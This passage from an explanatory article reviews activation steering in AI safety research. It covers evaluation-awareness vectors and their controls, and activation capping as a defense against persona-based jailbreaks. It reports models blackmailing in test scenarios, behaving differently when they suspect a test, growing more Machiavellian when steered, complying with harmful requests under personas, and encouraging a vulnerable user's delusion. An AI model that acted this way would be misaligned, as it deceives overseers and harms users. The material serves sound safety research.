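Averaging over several control vectors can hide their individual effects. Suppose a model blackmails in 30% of trials without steering. One control vector raises this to 60% and another lowers it to zero. Their average is still 30%, so the controls appear to have no effect, although each moved the rate by 30 points. A vector for evaluation awareness that raises the rate to 55% would then be 25 points above the control average, even though the first control raised the rate more.

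Researchers should therefore apply many unrelated vectors in both directions and compare the target vector's effect with the range of theirs. With 19 controls, a target vector with no special effect would have a 5% chance of ranking first. *SteerCheck* (2026) also covers which controls a researcher needs before attributing a change in behavior to a named direction.

Unrelated vectors had little effect on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the UK result does not refute Anthropic's findings. The two results may differ because of the model, the scenario or the steering strength. According to Smith, the UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detect real test-gaming, but advises caution about safety claims based on those experiments.

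Vectors for different beliefs about a test can also have different effects. The UK team had early success with vectors that change GLM-5's beliefs about a test's purpose, instead of whether it recognizes one. In the forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a version of Qwen was steered towards the idea of an automated grader, and another model judged its answers to open-ended questions to be less agreeable and more Machiavellian. One reader suggested that Qwen associates human evaluation with honest and cooperative behavior, so steering it away from human evaluation produces the opposite behavior.

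*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness in open reasoning models significantly affected safety, but that the effect varied from one model to another. Even a well-controlled result for one model may therefore not apply to its successor.

### Activation capping

The tests above use steering to expose bad behavior, but Lu and colleagues used it to prevent bad behavior by keeping a model close to its usual Assistant character. They had noticed that models drift from this character in some conversations, especially when a user is emotionally vulnerable or presses the model about its own nature.

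In one experiment, researchers asked Qwen 3 32B to play a role and then sent it a harmful request. The further the role had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone doesn't make a character harmful. Demons complied more often than angels, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the activation's component along the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average role to the default Assistant:

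h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0) · v

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If the component v·h is at least τ, the activation doesn't change. Otherwise, the rule adds just enough of v to raise the component to τ.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 6. An activation of (5, 6) has a component of 7.8 along v, which is above τ, so the rule leaves it unchanged. An activation of (4, 3) has a component of 4.8, so the rule adds 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8). This gives (4.72, 3.96), which has a component of exactly 6. Ordinary steering would have shifted both activations by the same amount.

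Lu and colleagues tried different minimums and ranges of layers on two models. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings put the minimum at the 25th percentile of the components in the role-play and Assistant answers, which was close to the Assistant's own average. Capping at that level therefore probably adjusts many ordinary Assistant answers, not only unusual ones.

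The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful question with instructions to adopt a persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. These figures may be a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same prompts and benchmarks to choose the settings.

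The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen encouraged the belief and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it responded more cautiously. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped version identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. They kept the user's messages fixed, so the replays don't show how a real user would have reacted to the new answers.

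Capping has limits as a defense. About 40% of the harmful answers remained, and all the jailbreaks in the main test relied on a persona. A model can also help with something harmful while remaining a polite and competent Assistant, and the axis may not detect this. The researchers also did not test attackers who know about the cap and adapt to it.

### A test instrument or a standing safeguard?

Steering is currently more useful for testing models than for protecting them in everyday use. A tester can try many vectors and strengths, discard garbled answers and read the rest. If one vector makes a model delete evidence, researchers can look for a realistic situation in which the unsteered model does the same. The vector can therefore help them find possible failures even if nobody knows exactly why it worked.

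Steering is much less useful for estimating how often a model would misbehave in real use. The 8–9% misbehavior rate in Sonnet 4.5 is not such an estimate, because the steering vectors may have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested. A rate of zero would be only weak reassurance, because the model may still have recognized the test. Developers therefore still need more realistic tests, as Anthropic concludes.

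Steering used as a permanent safeguard has to meet a higher standard, because it affects every conversation and its side effects reach users. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that steering ordinary traits such as openness can interfere with a model's safety training, even when the vector has no explicit connection to refusal. Developers would also need to recheck the vector, layer and strength after each model update, as they do for probes.

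Retraining may work better than steering. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compared steering with further fine-tuning on harmless data as ways to repair models that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Steering reduced the misalignment moderately, and the further fine-tuning reduced it more. At some layers, stronger steering damaged the output instead of reducing the misalignment further.

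Steering Claude to suspect a test all the time could do harm, even though Claude seems to behave better when it suspects one. A model that mistakes a real emergency for fiction could fail the person who needs help, and the automated-grading results suggest that some beliefs about being tested make behavior worse.

Capping is a more promising safeguard because it changes an activation only when the model drifts too far from its normal character. A developer could first run it alongside existing defenses on a small share of traffic, and measure how often it changes activations and whether it blocks legitimate role-play. The published tests only cover models with up to 70 billion parameters, so they don't show whether capping would work as well on a frontier model.
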